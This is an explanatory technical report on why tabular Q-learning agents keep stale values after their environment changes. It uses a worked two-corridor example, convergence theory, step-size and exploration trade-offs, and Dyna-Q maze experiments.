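# How a tabular reinforcement-learning agent keeps outdated values after its environment changes, and why it may not relearn

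## What does a tabular agent store, and when is a stored value stale?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In its simplest form, the agent keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation, and mostly takes the action with the highest number. The agent estimates these numbers from experience, and the table doesn't record when it learned them. If the environment changes, the agent keeps acting on the old numbers until new experience overwrites them.

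*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) describes an experiment that shows this failure on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent started in the centre, and a goal worth +100 lay in one corner. Every 300 episodes (an episode is one run from start to finish), the goal moved to the opposite corner. Averaged over 1,000 trials, a standard tabular agent needed about 256 episodes to settle after the first move. After the second and third moves, it had not settled by the end of the 300 episodes and still followed a policy suited to the goal's old position. The table was only part of the cause, because the agent's random exploration had also faded once, early on, and was never raised again.

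### States, actions and discounted reward

At each time step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The transitions, or dynamics, are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, call this a Markov decision process if the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

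The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future, so the total to maximise is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

We will use one small example throughout. From a start cell, the agent can go left or right into a one-way corridor. Its third action, counting this first move, brings the reward and ends the episode. The reward is 10 in the left corridor and 5 in the right, and all other rewards are 0. With γ = 0.9, going left from the start is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 and going right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05, so the best policy is to go left every time.

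### The Q-learning update

A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. The Q-table lists all of these estimates. In the two-route example it has six entries, two for the start cell and one for each of the two further cells in each corridor. The agent stores each entry separately, so revising one doesn't change the other five.

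Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, revises the table after every action. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The term r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the new evidence: the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting the old entry from it gives the TD error (for "temporal difference"). The step size α is the fraction of that error which one update closes.

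Suppose that partway through learning, with α = 0.1, the entry for going left from the start is 6 and the entry for the next cell is 9. The agent goes left and receives 0. The evidence is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, the TD error is 8.1 − 6 = 2.1, and the new entry is 6 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 6.21. The agent made this update before reaching the reward, using the stored 9 as its estimate of the reward still to come.

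This reliance on neighbouring entries makes learning move backwards from the reward, and old values fade the same way. If the table starts at zero and the agent goes left three times, the first run changes only the last entry in the corridor, from 0 to 1, because the earlier cells learn from entries that are still 0. On the second run, the middle entry rises to 0.09. The entry at the start cell, where the agent makes its choice, doesn't change until the third run, when it rises to 0.0081. Sutton and Barto show the same thing in a maze, where each episode adds one more step to the learned route.

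### How the agent chooses

An agent that always took the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value, would risk settling on a worse action too early. Sutton and Barto tested this on 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten actions each and noisy rewards. The greedy agent found the best action in only about a third of them. In the rest, its first samples of the best action gave low rewards, and it never returned to that action.

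The common remedy is ε-greedy choice, in which the agent picks at random from all the actions with probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action. In the two-route example with ε = 0.1, the agent goes left with probability 0.95 and right with probability 0.05, since half of its random choices are also left. Because it keeps exploring, an agent with ten actions and ε = 0.1 takes the best action only 91% of the time, even when it knows which one is best.

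Softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann exploration, grades the probabilities by the values. Abdallah and Kaisers (2016), in *Addressing Environment Non-Stationarity by Repeating Q-learning Updates*, give the usual form:

probability of a = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all actions b in the state, and the temperature τ sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. With values of 8.1 and 4.05, the agent goes right on about 1.7% of runs at a temperature of 1, about 12% at 2, and about 31% at 5. Under ε-greedy choice only the ranking matters, so the agent goes right on 5% of runs whether that action's value is 4.05 or 8.09. Softmax choice also depends on the size of the gap, so the more an entry overstates an action's value, the less often the agent tries the alternatives.

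The choice rule also determines what the agent learns about, because Q-learning updates an action's value only when the agent takes that action. Abdallah and Kaisers call the result a policy bias. With ε = 0.1, the agent updates the value of going right from the start cell on average once for every nineteen times it updates the value of going left, whatever the step size.

### What the convergence proof requires

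Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the true values, with probability 1, if the following hold (along with bounded rewards):

- The environment stays fixed. The mean reward depends only on the state and action, and the transition probabilities follow one unchanging law.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The step sizes for each entry add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

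The condition on step sizes has two parts. Their sum must be infinite, so that the updates can move an entry away from any starting value, however wrong. The sum of their squares must also be finite, so that the steps eventually become small enough for random fluctuations to die out. A step size of 1/n at the nth update meets both requirements. A constant step size such as 0.1 doesn't meet the second, so the entries keep fluctuating if rewards are noisy. The two-route example has no noise, so a constant step size works there too. Sutton and Barto consider the continued fluctuation desirable when the environment may change, since recent rewards then always keep some weight.

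A change in the environment violates the theorem's requirement that the environment stay fixed. The agent can still meet the other requirements, which concern its exploration and step sizes. If the environment changes once and then stays fixed, the theorem applies afresh from the moment of the change, with the old table as the starting values. Because the theorem allows any starting values, an agent that keeps meeting the other requirements will not be stuck with outdated values permanently.

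The theorem puts no limit on how long convergence can take. With step sizes of 1/n, if an entry was updated 1,000 times before the change, the next update removes only about a thousandth of its error. Many practical agents also let exploration fade, as in the grid experiment. If it fades to nothing, the agent stops trying some actions and the guarantee no longer applies. If the environment keeps changing, there is no single set of true values for the table to converge to.

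### Kinds of change

Even in a fixed environment, the evidence behind an update shifts during learning, because it includes other entries that are still changing. This report is about changes in the environment itself while the agent is acting in it, which are called non-stationarity. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves the term for change over time during ongoing interaction. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, sorts such settings by what changes, how the change unfolds over time, and what evidence of it reaches the agent. In the cases that matter most here, the agent isn't told about the change and has only its states and rewards as evidence.

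The rewards, the dynamics, or both may change, and the review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers work on all of these cases. For example, moving the goal to another corner changes the rewards, while putting a wall across a corridor changes the dynamics. A Q-value combines the two into one number, so an agent that stores only Q-values cannot tell from a TD error which of them has changed. De la Rosa and colleagues also study agents that gain a new action partway through, such as a jump over obstacles.

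An abrupt change happens at one moment between stable periods, while drift is gradual and continuing, though some authors use "drift" for both. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models drift with a hidden quantity that varies like a noisy sine wave and alters the dynamics, so old conditions can return. The distinction between abrupt change and drift depends partly on the time scale. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that time in these problems comes in discrete steps, so even a smooth change looks abrupt from one step to the next.

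The variation budget, a common measure of how much an environment changes, doesn't distinguish sudden changes from gradual ones. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) defines the budget for rewards as the largest change in any reward from each episode to the next, added up over the whole run. It defines a separate budget for transition probabilities. A reward that falls by 10 at once adds as much to the budget as one that falls by 1 ten times.

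For a greedy agent, the most important distinction is between changes for the worse, which lower the value of what it currently does, and changes for the better, which raise the value of something it doesn't do. Sutton and Barto illustrate both with mazes. Their agent, Dyna-Q, is a Q-learner that also learns a model of the maze and trains on simulated steps from that model between real steps. In the blocking maze, the short route to the goal closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened elsewhere. The agent wandered behind the barrier for a while, earning nothing, and then found the new route. In the shortcut maze, a shorter route opened after 3,000 steps and the old one stayed as it was. The agent never switched, because nothing on its usual route indicated that the shortcut existed.

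### Stale values and what they cost

A stale value is a Q-value that was about right before the environment changed but is wrong for the current environment. In *Space-sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish the problem of relying on old information from that of having no information. Only the first requires a changing environment. An entry that the agent has never updated may be badly wrong, but it isn't stale because it still holds its starting value.

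Their analysis also gives a simple limit on how wrong an entry can become without an update. If the true value moves by at most Δ per time step and the agent last updated the entry τ steps ago, the current error is at most the error at that update plus Δ × τ. For example, if true values move by up to 0.01 per step, an entry that was off by 0.2 at its last update could be off by as much as 5.2 after 500 steps. This is a worst case, since the true value might also move back toward the stored one.

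In the two-route example the change is abrupt and comes in two variants. In one, the left reward later falls from 10 to 0. In the other, the left reward stays at 10 and the right reward rises from 5 to 20. These are the true values of all six entries:

| Entry | Before the change | Left reward falls to 0 | Right reward rises to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start cell, go left | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| First left cell, go on | 9 | 0 | 9 |
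| Second left cell, go on | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Start cell, go right | 4.05 | 4.05 | 16.2 |
| First right cell, go on | 4.5 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Second right cell, go on | 5 | 5 | 20 |

An agent that had learned the first column perfectly would hold three stale values after either change. The stale values are on the route it usually takes if the left reward falls, and on the route it avoids if the right reward rises. In the second case, every entry it regularly uses is still correct.

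A stale value leads to a bad decision only when it ranks the wrong action highest. If the left reward had fallen only to 6, going left would be worth 4.86, well below the stored 8.1 but still better than going right. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) describes how, in ordinary Q-learning, values learned from the old environment's rewards bias the choice of action after the switch to a new one. *Heuristics, Answer Set Programming and Markov Decision Process* (2019) reports on a spatial puzzle that changed after 2,000 interactions. An agent combining reinforcement learning with logic programming kept its Q-table through the change and did not reach the new optimal policy, while a Q-learning agent that reset its table did better. The agents also differed in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that keeping the old table caused the worse result.

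The usual measure of the harm is dynamic regret, the total reward lost compared with a policy that is optimal for the environment at each moment. Nonaka and colleagues compute it by subtracting the value of the policy the agent followed in each episode from the value of the best policy for that episode, then summing the differences. Comparing the agent with one fixed policy would be too lenient, because there may be no single policy that does well both before and after a change. Dynamic regret is still a flawed measure when the environment keeps changing. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that the sum of the optimum for each moment's environment does not in general equal the most that any policy could earn in the changing one.

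The two-route example avoids that difficulty because each episode is short and the change falls between episodes. With undiscounted reward, each trip on the left route adds 5 to the dynamic regret after the left reward has fallen to 0. If the right reward has instead risen to 20, each trip on the left route adds 10, although the agent still collects 10 per trip as before.

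## How long does a stale value last in an action the agent keeps taking?

In the two-route example, the agent keeps going left after the left reward has fallen from 10 to 0, because its table still values that route at 8.1. Every trip provides evidence that the stored value is too high, so the agent will eventually switch, though it may take many trips. The counts below measure updates to the affected entries, not time steps. An action the agent has stopped taking gets no updates, so its value can stay wrong for as long as the agent avoids it.

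### A single entry

The simplest case is an entry whose action brings the changed reward directly, like the one for the second cell of the left corridor. With a constant step size, the share of the error that remains after n updates is

(1 − α)ⁿ

At α = 0.1, the entry loses 50% of its error in 7 updates, 90% in 22, and 99% in 44. Sutton and Barto obtain the same factor by writing the entry as a weighted average, in which the starting value has weight (1 − α)ⁿ after n updates and older rewards have less weight than recent ones. These weights don't depend on how long the agent had been learning before the change, so a value that held steady for 10,000 updates fades as fast as one that held steady for 100.

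With step sizes of 1/n, the entry is the plain average of every reward the action has ever brought, and the agent's history matters a great deal. Suppose the action brought N rewards with mean m₀ before the change and has brought k rewards with mean m₁ since. The entry is now (Nm₀ + km₁)/(N + k). If a rival action is worth c, somewhere between m₁ and m₀, the entry drops below the rival's value once

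k > N(m₀ − c)/(c − m₁)

For an agent that averages all its samples, the number of new samples needed is proportional to the number of old ones. Suppose N = 1,000 old samples average m₀ = 1, new samples average m₁ = 0, and the rival action's value is c = 0.5. The average takes 1,000 new samples to fall to the rival's value and one more to fall below it. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate falls below it after 7. The difference is larger when the rival's value is lower. If c is only 0.1, the averaging agent needs 9,000 samples to reach it, while the agent with the constant step size needs 22 to fall below it.

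Sutton and Barto criticize sample averages for treating the beginning of learning as a special event. They also observe that step sizes that guarantee convergence are common in theoretical work but rare in applications.

### Why a path takes longer

The agent in the two-route example makes its choice at the start cell, two steps before the changed reward. The change reaches that cell's entry only through neighbouring entries, so the entry takes much longer to correct. We calculate the exact delay below, using our own derivation rather than a published one.

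Let d be the number of steps between an entry and the changed reward, so that d is 0 for the second left cell, 1 for the first left cell, and 2 for the choice at the start. Let f(d, n) be the share of its original error that an entry still has after n trips. The agent updates entries in the order it travels. When it updates the entry at distance d, the next entry still holds its value from the previous trip. The update keeps a share 1 − α of the entry's own error and takes in a share α of its neighbour's:

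f(d, n) = (1 − α) f(d, n − 1) + α f(d − 1, n − 1)

At d = 0 the second term is zero, because the evidence there is the real reward. The discount factor cancels because an update multiplies the neighbour's error by γ, and the entry's original error was also γ times the neighbour's.

Coin tosses obey the same equation. Take a coin that lands heads with probability α. There are two ways to get at most d heads in n tosses. Either the last toss is tails and the earlier ones gave at most d heads, or the last toss is heads and the earlier ones gave at most d − 1. Both quantities also start at 1 when n = 0, so they are equal throughout:

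share of the error left = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ d)

The formula assumes that:

- the transitions are deterministic and the step size is constant;
- the agent makes one-step updates and passes through each entry once per trip;
- the values were correct before the change, and only the reward at the end of the path has changed;
- the greedy path hasn't switched, so the maximum in each later state still picks the same action.

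If a cell along the path has another exit, the last condition fails once the falling value drops below that exit's value. The earlier entries then move towards the exit's value. With noisy rewards, the formula gives the average error after a fixed number of trips.

For the left corridor with α = 0.1, it gives these values:

| Trips left since the change | Second left cell, go on | First left cell, go on | Start cell, go left |
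|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 4.78 | 7.65 | 7.89 |
| 17 | 1.67 | 4.34 | 6.17 |
| 27 | 0.58 | 2.09 | 3.93 |

The agent switches to going right after 27 left trips, when its value for going left falls below 4.05, the value of going right. By the seventh trip, the error in the entry next to the reward has fallen by more than half, but the error in the entry that determines the choice has fallen by less than 3%. With ε = 0.1, the agent still goes right in about one episode in twenty, so 27 left trips take about 28 episodes. The agent loses 5 units of reward on each left trip, or 135 in total.

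As a rule of thumb, an entry d steps from the change loses half of its error after about (d + 0.7)/α trips. At α = 0.1, that is 57 trips for an entry five steps away and 107 for one ten steps away.

The agent takes longer to change its choice when the reward drops by less. If the left reward falls to 4 instead of 0, the true value of going left is 3.24. The start entry must lose five-sixths of its error before it drops below 4.05, which takes 45 trips. The agent loses only 1 unit of reward per trip, or 45 in total, which is a third of its loss from the bigger drop.

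### Shrinking step sizes and distant rewards

With step sizes of 1/n, a stale value lasts much longer on a path than in a single entry. Suppose the values in the left corridor were correct when the environment changed, and the agent had already updated each entry 1,000 times. The coin argument still applies, but the chance of heads is now 1/1,001 on the first toss, 1/1,002 on the second, and so on. The start entry takes about 13,500 trips to lose half of its error, compared with 1,000 for a single entry and 27 for the same path with α = 0.1.

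The published theory allows for even slower convergence. Szepesvari (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, proved an upper bound on the error of Q-learning with step sizes of this kind. When γ is close to 1, the bound shrinks in proportion to

1 / t^(R(1 − γ))

where t is the number of steps and R is the frequency of the least-sampled entry divided by that of the most-sampled one. With equal sampling and γ = 0.9, the exponent is 0.1, so t must grow 1,024-fold to halve the bound. With γ = 0.99, t must grow by a factor of about 10³⁰. Uneven sampling makes the exponent smaller still.

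The bound allows a long delay because the evidence for one entry can include errors from others. In the worst case, the next state's value is just as wrong as the entry being updated, as when an action leads back to its own state. The evidence then carries γ times the same error, so a step size of 1/n removes only a share (1 − γ)/n of it. In a one-way corridor, errors don't feed back like this and eventually fade almost as fast as 1/t, so the bound greatly overstates the delay. Szepesvari's proof also assumes that the agent draws its samples independently with fixed frequencies, which an agent following its own changing policy doesn't do.

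*Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) shows that with step sizes of 1/n, convergence time can grow exponentially in 1/(1 − γ). It gives a simple example in which this happens, so the slow rate is not just a product of a loose proof. With step sizes of 1/n^ω, where ω is between ½ and 1, the time grows only polynomially in 1/(1 − γ). These step sizes still meet the conditions of the convergence proof, and they respond faster to a change. If ω = 0.6, an entry with 1,000 earlier updates loses half of its error in about 44 more updates, compared with 1,000 more for step sizes of 1/n.

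A constant step size avoids most of the problem. When an action leads back to its own state, each update removes a fraction α(1 − γ) of the remaining error, no matter how many updates came before. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that fraction is 1%, so the error halves in 69 updates.

### Multi-step updates and replay

Much of the delay on a path comes from passing information back one entry per trip. A multi-step update uses several real rewards before it relies on the table. The two-step evidence for an action is

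r₁ + γr₂ + γ² max Q(s″, a″)

where s″ is the state two moves later. In the left corridor, this connects the start cell directly to the second left cell, and the agent switches after 17 trips instead of 27. Three-step evidence reaches the reward itself, so the start entry fades like a single entry and the agent switches after 7 trips. In general, m-step updates replace d in the binomial formula with d/m, rounded down.

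Multi-step updates have two disadvantages. Each extra reward in the sum adds noise, and the sum may include the result of a random exploratory action, which doesn't show how well the agent would do by acting greedily. To keep learning greedy values, the agent must cut the sum short at that point or correct for the exploratory action.

Reversing the order of updates does little by itself when α is small. Suppose the agent waits until the end of each trip and then updates the last cell first. The effect of the change can now reach the start cell in a single trip. But with α = 0.1, each update moves an entry only a tenth of the way toward its target, so the agent still needs 25 trips, down from 27. With α = 1, it would need one trip instead of three.

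Repeating the updates works better, and an agent with a learned model, like Dyna-Q, can repeat them on simulated trips. If its model stores the latest outcome of each action, the model records the left reward as 0 after one real trip, and every simulated trip after that corrects the table as much as a real one. With ten simulated trips after each real trip, the agent switches after three real trips and loses 15 in reward to the delay instead of 135, and with 26 it switches after one real trip.

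Szepesvari drew a similar conclusion from his convergence bound, finding that learning through a model converges faster than Q-learning and speeds up further as the agent uses more computation on each new estimate. However, his analysis concerned a fixed environment and a model that averages all past observations. After a change, such a model is out of date. If the left corridor gave a reward of 10 on 1,000 trips before the change, the model will predict a reward above 5 until the agent has made 1,000 more trips. Until then, extra simulation only makes the table match a wrong model more closely. Replaying stored experiences has the same weakness. If nine-tenths of the stored trips ended with the old reward of 10, replay pulls the last entry towards 9.

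Practice also takes time, and the environment may change in the meantime. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must reach a moving target. In ten seconds, the robot can interact with its environment ten times and make one policy update after each interaction, or interact four times and make three updates after each. Interacting more often improves its prediction of where the target will be but leaves its policy poorly trained, while interacting less often brings the policy close to optimal for a less accurate prediction. The paper's method sets the training time by balancing these two errors, and the best choice depends on how fast the environment changes.

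### What a large step size costs

Raising α is the quickest way to correct a single entry. At α = 1, one update replaces the old value, but if rewards are noisy, the entry repeats the latest reward, including its noise.

Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, gives a formula that covers this case. If the true value is fixed and the noise in each reward is independent with variance σ², an entry that learns directly from rewards settles at a mean-square error of

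ασ²/(2 − α)

The table below sets its square root beside the delays calculated earlier.

| α | Updates for a single entry to lose more than half its error | Left trips before the agent switches | Typical error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 268 | 0.07σ |
| 0.1 | 7 | 27 | 0.23σ |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 0.58σ |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | σ |

The trip counts are for the example without noise. How much noise matters depends on the gap between the actions' values. Suppose the best action is worth 1, the other is worth 0.5, and the rewards have normally distributed noise with σ = 1. If the agent keeps sampling the best action and knows the other's value exactly, its estimate of the best action will be below 0.5 about 1.5% of the time at α = 0.1 and 19% of the time at α = 0.5. A greedy agent would then switch to the other action and might not come back.

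Noise that persists from one reward to the next is harder to average out. With a step size of α = 0.1, Khodadadian's formula gives a mean-square error about 2.6 times as large when successive errors have a correlation of 0.5 as when they are uncorrelated. Correlation also arises when the agent learns from one continuous run, since each state depends on the one before. *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (2026) derives an error bound for this setting that includes a term for the correlation, which vanishes as the step size shrinks.

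### Following a continuing drift

An agent with a constant step size eventually catches up after an abrupt change, apart from noise, but it never catches up with steady drift. If the true value of a single entry moves by Δ per update, the entry settles about Δ/α behind it. With a drift of 0.01 and α = 0.1, the entry stays 0.1 behind. On a path, the delay grows with distance from the reward. An entry d steps before a drifting reward reflects conditions from about (d + 1)/α trips earlier, which is 30 trips for the start cell of the corridor. With a sample average, the delay keeps growing, because under steady drift the average reflects conditions from halfway back through its whole history.

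A larger step size reduces this lag but lets in more noise. Khodadadian bounds the combined effect for estimates that follow a moving target. For independent noise, the squared error added up over T steps is at most

D²/(ακ) + ασ²T/(κ(2 − ακ)) + W/(α²κ²)

Here D is the initial error and W is the sum of the squared changes in the target. The constant κ measures how strongly each update pulls the estimate towards the target. It is 1 when the agent learns directly from rewards, and 1 − γ in Khodadadian's example of a process with a single state. The three terms come from the initial error, the noise and the lag. If the initial error is zero, a simplified version of the bound is smallest at

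α = (2W/(κσ²T))^(1/3)

as long as this is no more than 1. The best step size therefore grows with the cube root of W.

W sums squared changes, so it is larger for an abrupt change than for gradual drift of the same total size, whereas the variation budget is the same for both. Suppose the target moves by 1 in total over 1,000 steps, with σ = 1 and κ = 1. If it moves all at once, W is 1 and the formula gives a recommended step size of about 0.13. If it moves by the same amount at each step, W is about 0.001 and the recommended step size is about 0.013.

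Khodadadian also proved a limit for a simple model with one changing number and normally distributed noise. Over a certain range of drift, no method, even one that uses future observations, can improve on the worst-case error of the right constant step size by more than a constant factor. But the results for reinforcement learning cover only the estimation of values under a given policy, and they require a simulator that can sample from every state. A Q-learning agent chooses its own samples, and its errors affect which ones it collects.

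Other work on tracking reaches similar conclusions. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) studies tracking the minimum of a changing function instead of a Q-value. With a constant step size, the error shrinks to a floor that is partly due to noise and partly due to drift, and no step size removes both parts. The paper shows that the error reaches the floor sooner if the step size starts large and is reduced in stages towards the best constant value. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent uses the same update rule to predict a randomly drifting number. The best step size falls as the drift slows, because older observations stay useful for longer.

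These formulas assume that the designer knows how much noise and drift there is. Khodadadian's alternative runs several copies of the learner with step sizes of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and gives more weight to those that have predicted best. For 1,000 steps this takes 11 copies. Scoring them requires a separate unbiased observation of the true value at every step, which a Q-learning agent doesn't normally have.

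A lagging value does not always lead to a wrong choice. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) shows that if no optimal Q-value moves by more than some amount, the gap between the best and second-best actions shrinks by at most twice that amount. The same reasoning applies to errors in the table. In the two-route example the gap is 4.05, so the agent still chooses correctly as long as both entries at the start cell are within 2 of their true values. When two actions are nearly tied, even a small lag can reverse their order, although the mistake reduces the agent's return only slightly at first.

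Zhang and colleagues also bound the error in the whole table. After each step, it is at most a fixed fraction of the previous error, plus contributions from the environment's movement, noise and bias. The table catches up completely only if the environment settles down and the noise and bias fade. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) similarly argues that Q-learning in a changing environment stays stable if the environment's deviation from a fixed model is bounded and shrinks suitably over time.

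The theory doesn't establish how an agent should adjust its step size while learning. Khodadadian's formula gives a larger step size when drift increases, whereas HT-RL, a method Zhang and colleagues propose for neural-network agents, makes it smaller to keep learning stable. In a simulated lunar-landing task with noisy drift, HT-RL raised the final score of a standard deep Q-learning agent from 105 to 263. HT-RL also adjusts two other settings, so this result doesn't show that the smaller step size caused the improvement.

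## Why does the agent miss changes that would help it?

In the two-route example, an agent that keeps going left after the reward on the right has risen to 20 still collects 10 on every trip, and every TD error on its route is zero. Its three stale entries are on the right-hand route, and it can correct them only by going there.

The agent does discover a change for the worse, because the change lies on the route it already takes. In general, an agent corrects an action's value when it is too high, because it tries that action, but a value that is too low stays wrong because the agent avoids the action.

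A change detector that sees only the rewards and TD errors on the agent's usual route can't detect a change on another route. Some methods that adjust exploration automatically have the same problem. *Dynamic neighbourhood optimisation for task allocation using multi-agent learning* (Creech, Criado Pacheco and Miles, 2021) proposes an agent that explores more when its recent rewards differ from its longer-term rewards. In the two-route example, these stay equal after the reward on the right route rises, so the agent would explore only as much as it does when its rewards are stable.

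### The wait in the two-route example

The binomial formula for errors on a path also works for values that are too low. The stored value of going right is 4.05 and the true value is now 16.2, so after n trips to the right the entry is

16.2 − 12.15 × P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ 2)

The agent switches once its value for going right exceeds 8.1, its value for going left. With α = 0.1, the value for going right reaches 7.98 after 20 right trips and 8.32 after 21, so the agent needs 21 trips to switch.

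With ε = 0.1, the agent goes right in one episode out of twenty, so 21 right trips take about 420 episodes. With ε = 0.01 they take about 4,200, and with ε = 0 the agent never switches. At ε = 0.1, the agent makes about 399 left trips before it switches, losing 10 on each, or 3,990 in total. When the left reward fell to 0, the same agent switched after about 28 episodes and lost 135. That switch took 27 updates and this one takes 21, but here the agent makes the updates it needs in only one episode out of twenty.

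With softmax choice, the agent tries an action more often as its value rises, so most of the wait comes early. At a temperature of 1, the 21 trips to the right take about 610 episodes on average, with about 500 of those episodes needed for the first ten trips. At a temperature of 2, the whole wait is about 120 episodes, but the agent also goes right on 12% of trips before the change, when going right is a mistake.

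Exploring more shortens the wait, but the agent constantly loses reward by exploring. Before the change, each trip to the right lowers its reward by 5, so an ε-greedy agent loses 2.5ε per episode on average. It loses about another 420/ε during the wait after the change. If the change comes after N episodes, the total loss is smallest at ε = √(168/N), which is 0.13 for N = 10,000 and 0.013 for N = 1,000,000. A designer who doesn't know how often the environment will change can't make this calculation.

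### When exploration fades

Many agents reduce ε over time, on the reasonable assumption that they need less exploration as they learn. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) describes the trade-off. The agent's actions can converge to the best ones if exploration decays, but it then adapts more slowly. An agent that keeps exploring stays adaptable but never settles fully on the best actions.

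How much adaptability is left depends on the schedule. Suppose ε shrinks by a constant factor ρ after every episode, and the right reward rises when ε has reached ε₀. The expected number of right trips from then on, over the agent's entire future, is

½(ε₀ + ε₀ρ + ε₀ρ² + …) = ε₀ / (2(1 − ρ))

With ε₀ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.99, the expected number is 5. The agent needs 21, and the probability that it ever makes that many is less than one in a million. With ρ = 0.999, the expected number is 50, which is normally enough. But if the change comes later, when ε has fallen to 0.01, the expected number is again 5.

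With a slower schedule, the agent can still make infinitely many future tries. Singh and colleagues prove that this holds if ε equals c/n on the nth visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1. But the guarantee has little practical value after a change, because the expected number of right trips between visit N and visit M to the start cell is only about (c/2) ln(M/N). Even with c close to 1, the agent would have to multiply its total visits by more than 10¹⁸ to expect 21 right trips.

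*Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* (2025) notes that Q-learning in a continuing, changing task needs a policy that never stops exploring, such as ε-greedy with an ε that doesn't shrink to zero. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that Q-learning converges in environments that switch among several modes, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often in each mode. Trips to the right corridor when its reward was 5 don't count towards the tries needed after the reward rises to 20. Even when the agent meets this condition, the table converges to one fixed set of values and doesn't follow each switch.

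In *Intrinsically Motivated Acquisition of Modular Slow Features for Humanoids*, Kompella and Wiskott (2017) tested a different kind of learner, an agent that chooses which of several data streams to watch and earns reward for progress in learning to summarise them. One of three streams at first contained only zeros. When the decaying ε reached a chosen level, the researchers replaced that stream with one that was easier to learn than the other two, which made it the best one to watch. They tested 14 levels of ε, with ten runs at each. The agent consistently learned the new best policy if the change came while ε was above a certain threshold, and kept the old policy if it came later. The results were less consistent close to the threshold, which Kompella and Wiskott call the "point-of-no-return".

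The threshold was between about 0.65 and 0.89, depending on how strongly the reward favoured staying with a stream that the agent had nearly mastered. At these values the agent still acted at random more than half the time, but it had little exploration left. In the preceding experiment, whose settings this one largely reused, ε fell by 5% per iteration once it was below 0.8. From that point the agent could expect only about 0.8/0.05 = 16 more random choices. It also averaged rewards over its entire history, so later rewards had little effect on its estimates. A Q-learner with a constant step size and a slower decay of ε would have a much lower threshold.

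### Improvements that need several unfamiliar steps

The two-route example makes discovery easy, because one exploratory action takes the agent into the right corridor and it can't turn back. In an open maze, the agent can return to its usual route at every step. Suppose a shortcut requires k actions in a row that are not greedy. With A actions per state, ε-greedy choice picks each of them with probability ε/A, so the probability of completing the detour on one attempt is

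(ε/A)ᵏ

With four actions and ε = 0.1, the chance of taking the non-greedy actions a detour requires is 1 in 40 for one step, 1 in 64,000 for three steps in a row and about 1 in 100 million for five. An agent that completes only part of the detour usually learns nothing useful, because the greedy actions in the cells it reaches still lead back to the old route. The first time a one-step Q-learner completes the detour, it raises only the value of the last action, so it must return several times before the improvement reaches the cell where the two routes divide.

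### The maze experiments

The blocking maze and the shortcut maze come from Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, which compared three agents. The first was the Dyna-Q agent described earlier. The second, Dyna-Q+, added a bonus for actions it had not tried recently. The third, Dyna-AHC, stored its policy separately from its values. All three took ten simulated steps for each real one.

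In the blocking maze, averaged over 50 runs, both Dyna-Q agents reliably found the new route about 800 steps after the short one closed, while Dyna-AHC received almost no reward for the rest of the 2,000-step test. This maze combined a harmful change, the closed route, with a helpful one, the new opening. The closure cut off the Dyna-Q agents' reward and drove them off their old path, and they came across the new opening while searching.

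In the shortcut maze, the long route still worked after the shortcut opened, and only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. Sutton and Barto point out that even an ε-greedy agent is very unlikely to take enough exploratory steps in a row to discover it.

Planning doesn't help Dyna-Q here because its model is outdated in the same place as its value table. The last time the agent tried to pass through the barrier at that point, it stayed where it was, so every simulated attempt has the same result. More planning therefore makes the agent less likely to return and try again.

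Planning helps once the agent has discovered the change. In the two-route example, one real trip to the right puts the new reward of 20 into the model, and 20 simulated trips can then replace the other 20 real ones. At ε = 0.1, this cuts the expected wait from 420 episodes to the 20 it takes, on average, for the agent to make that first real trip.

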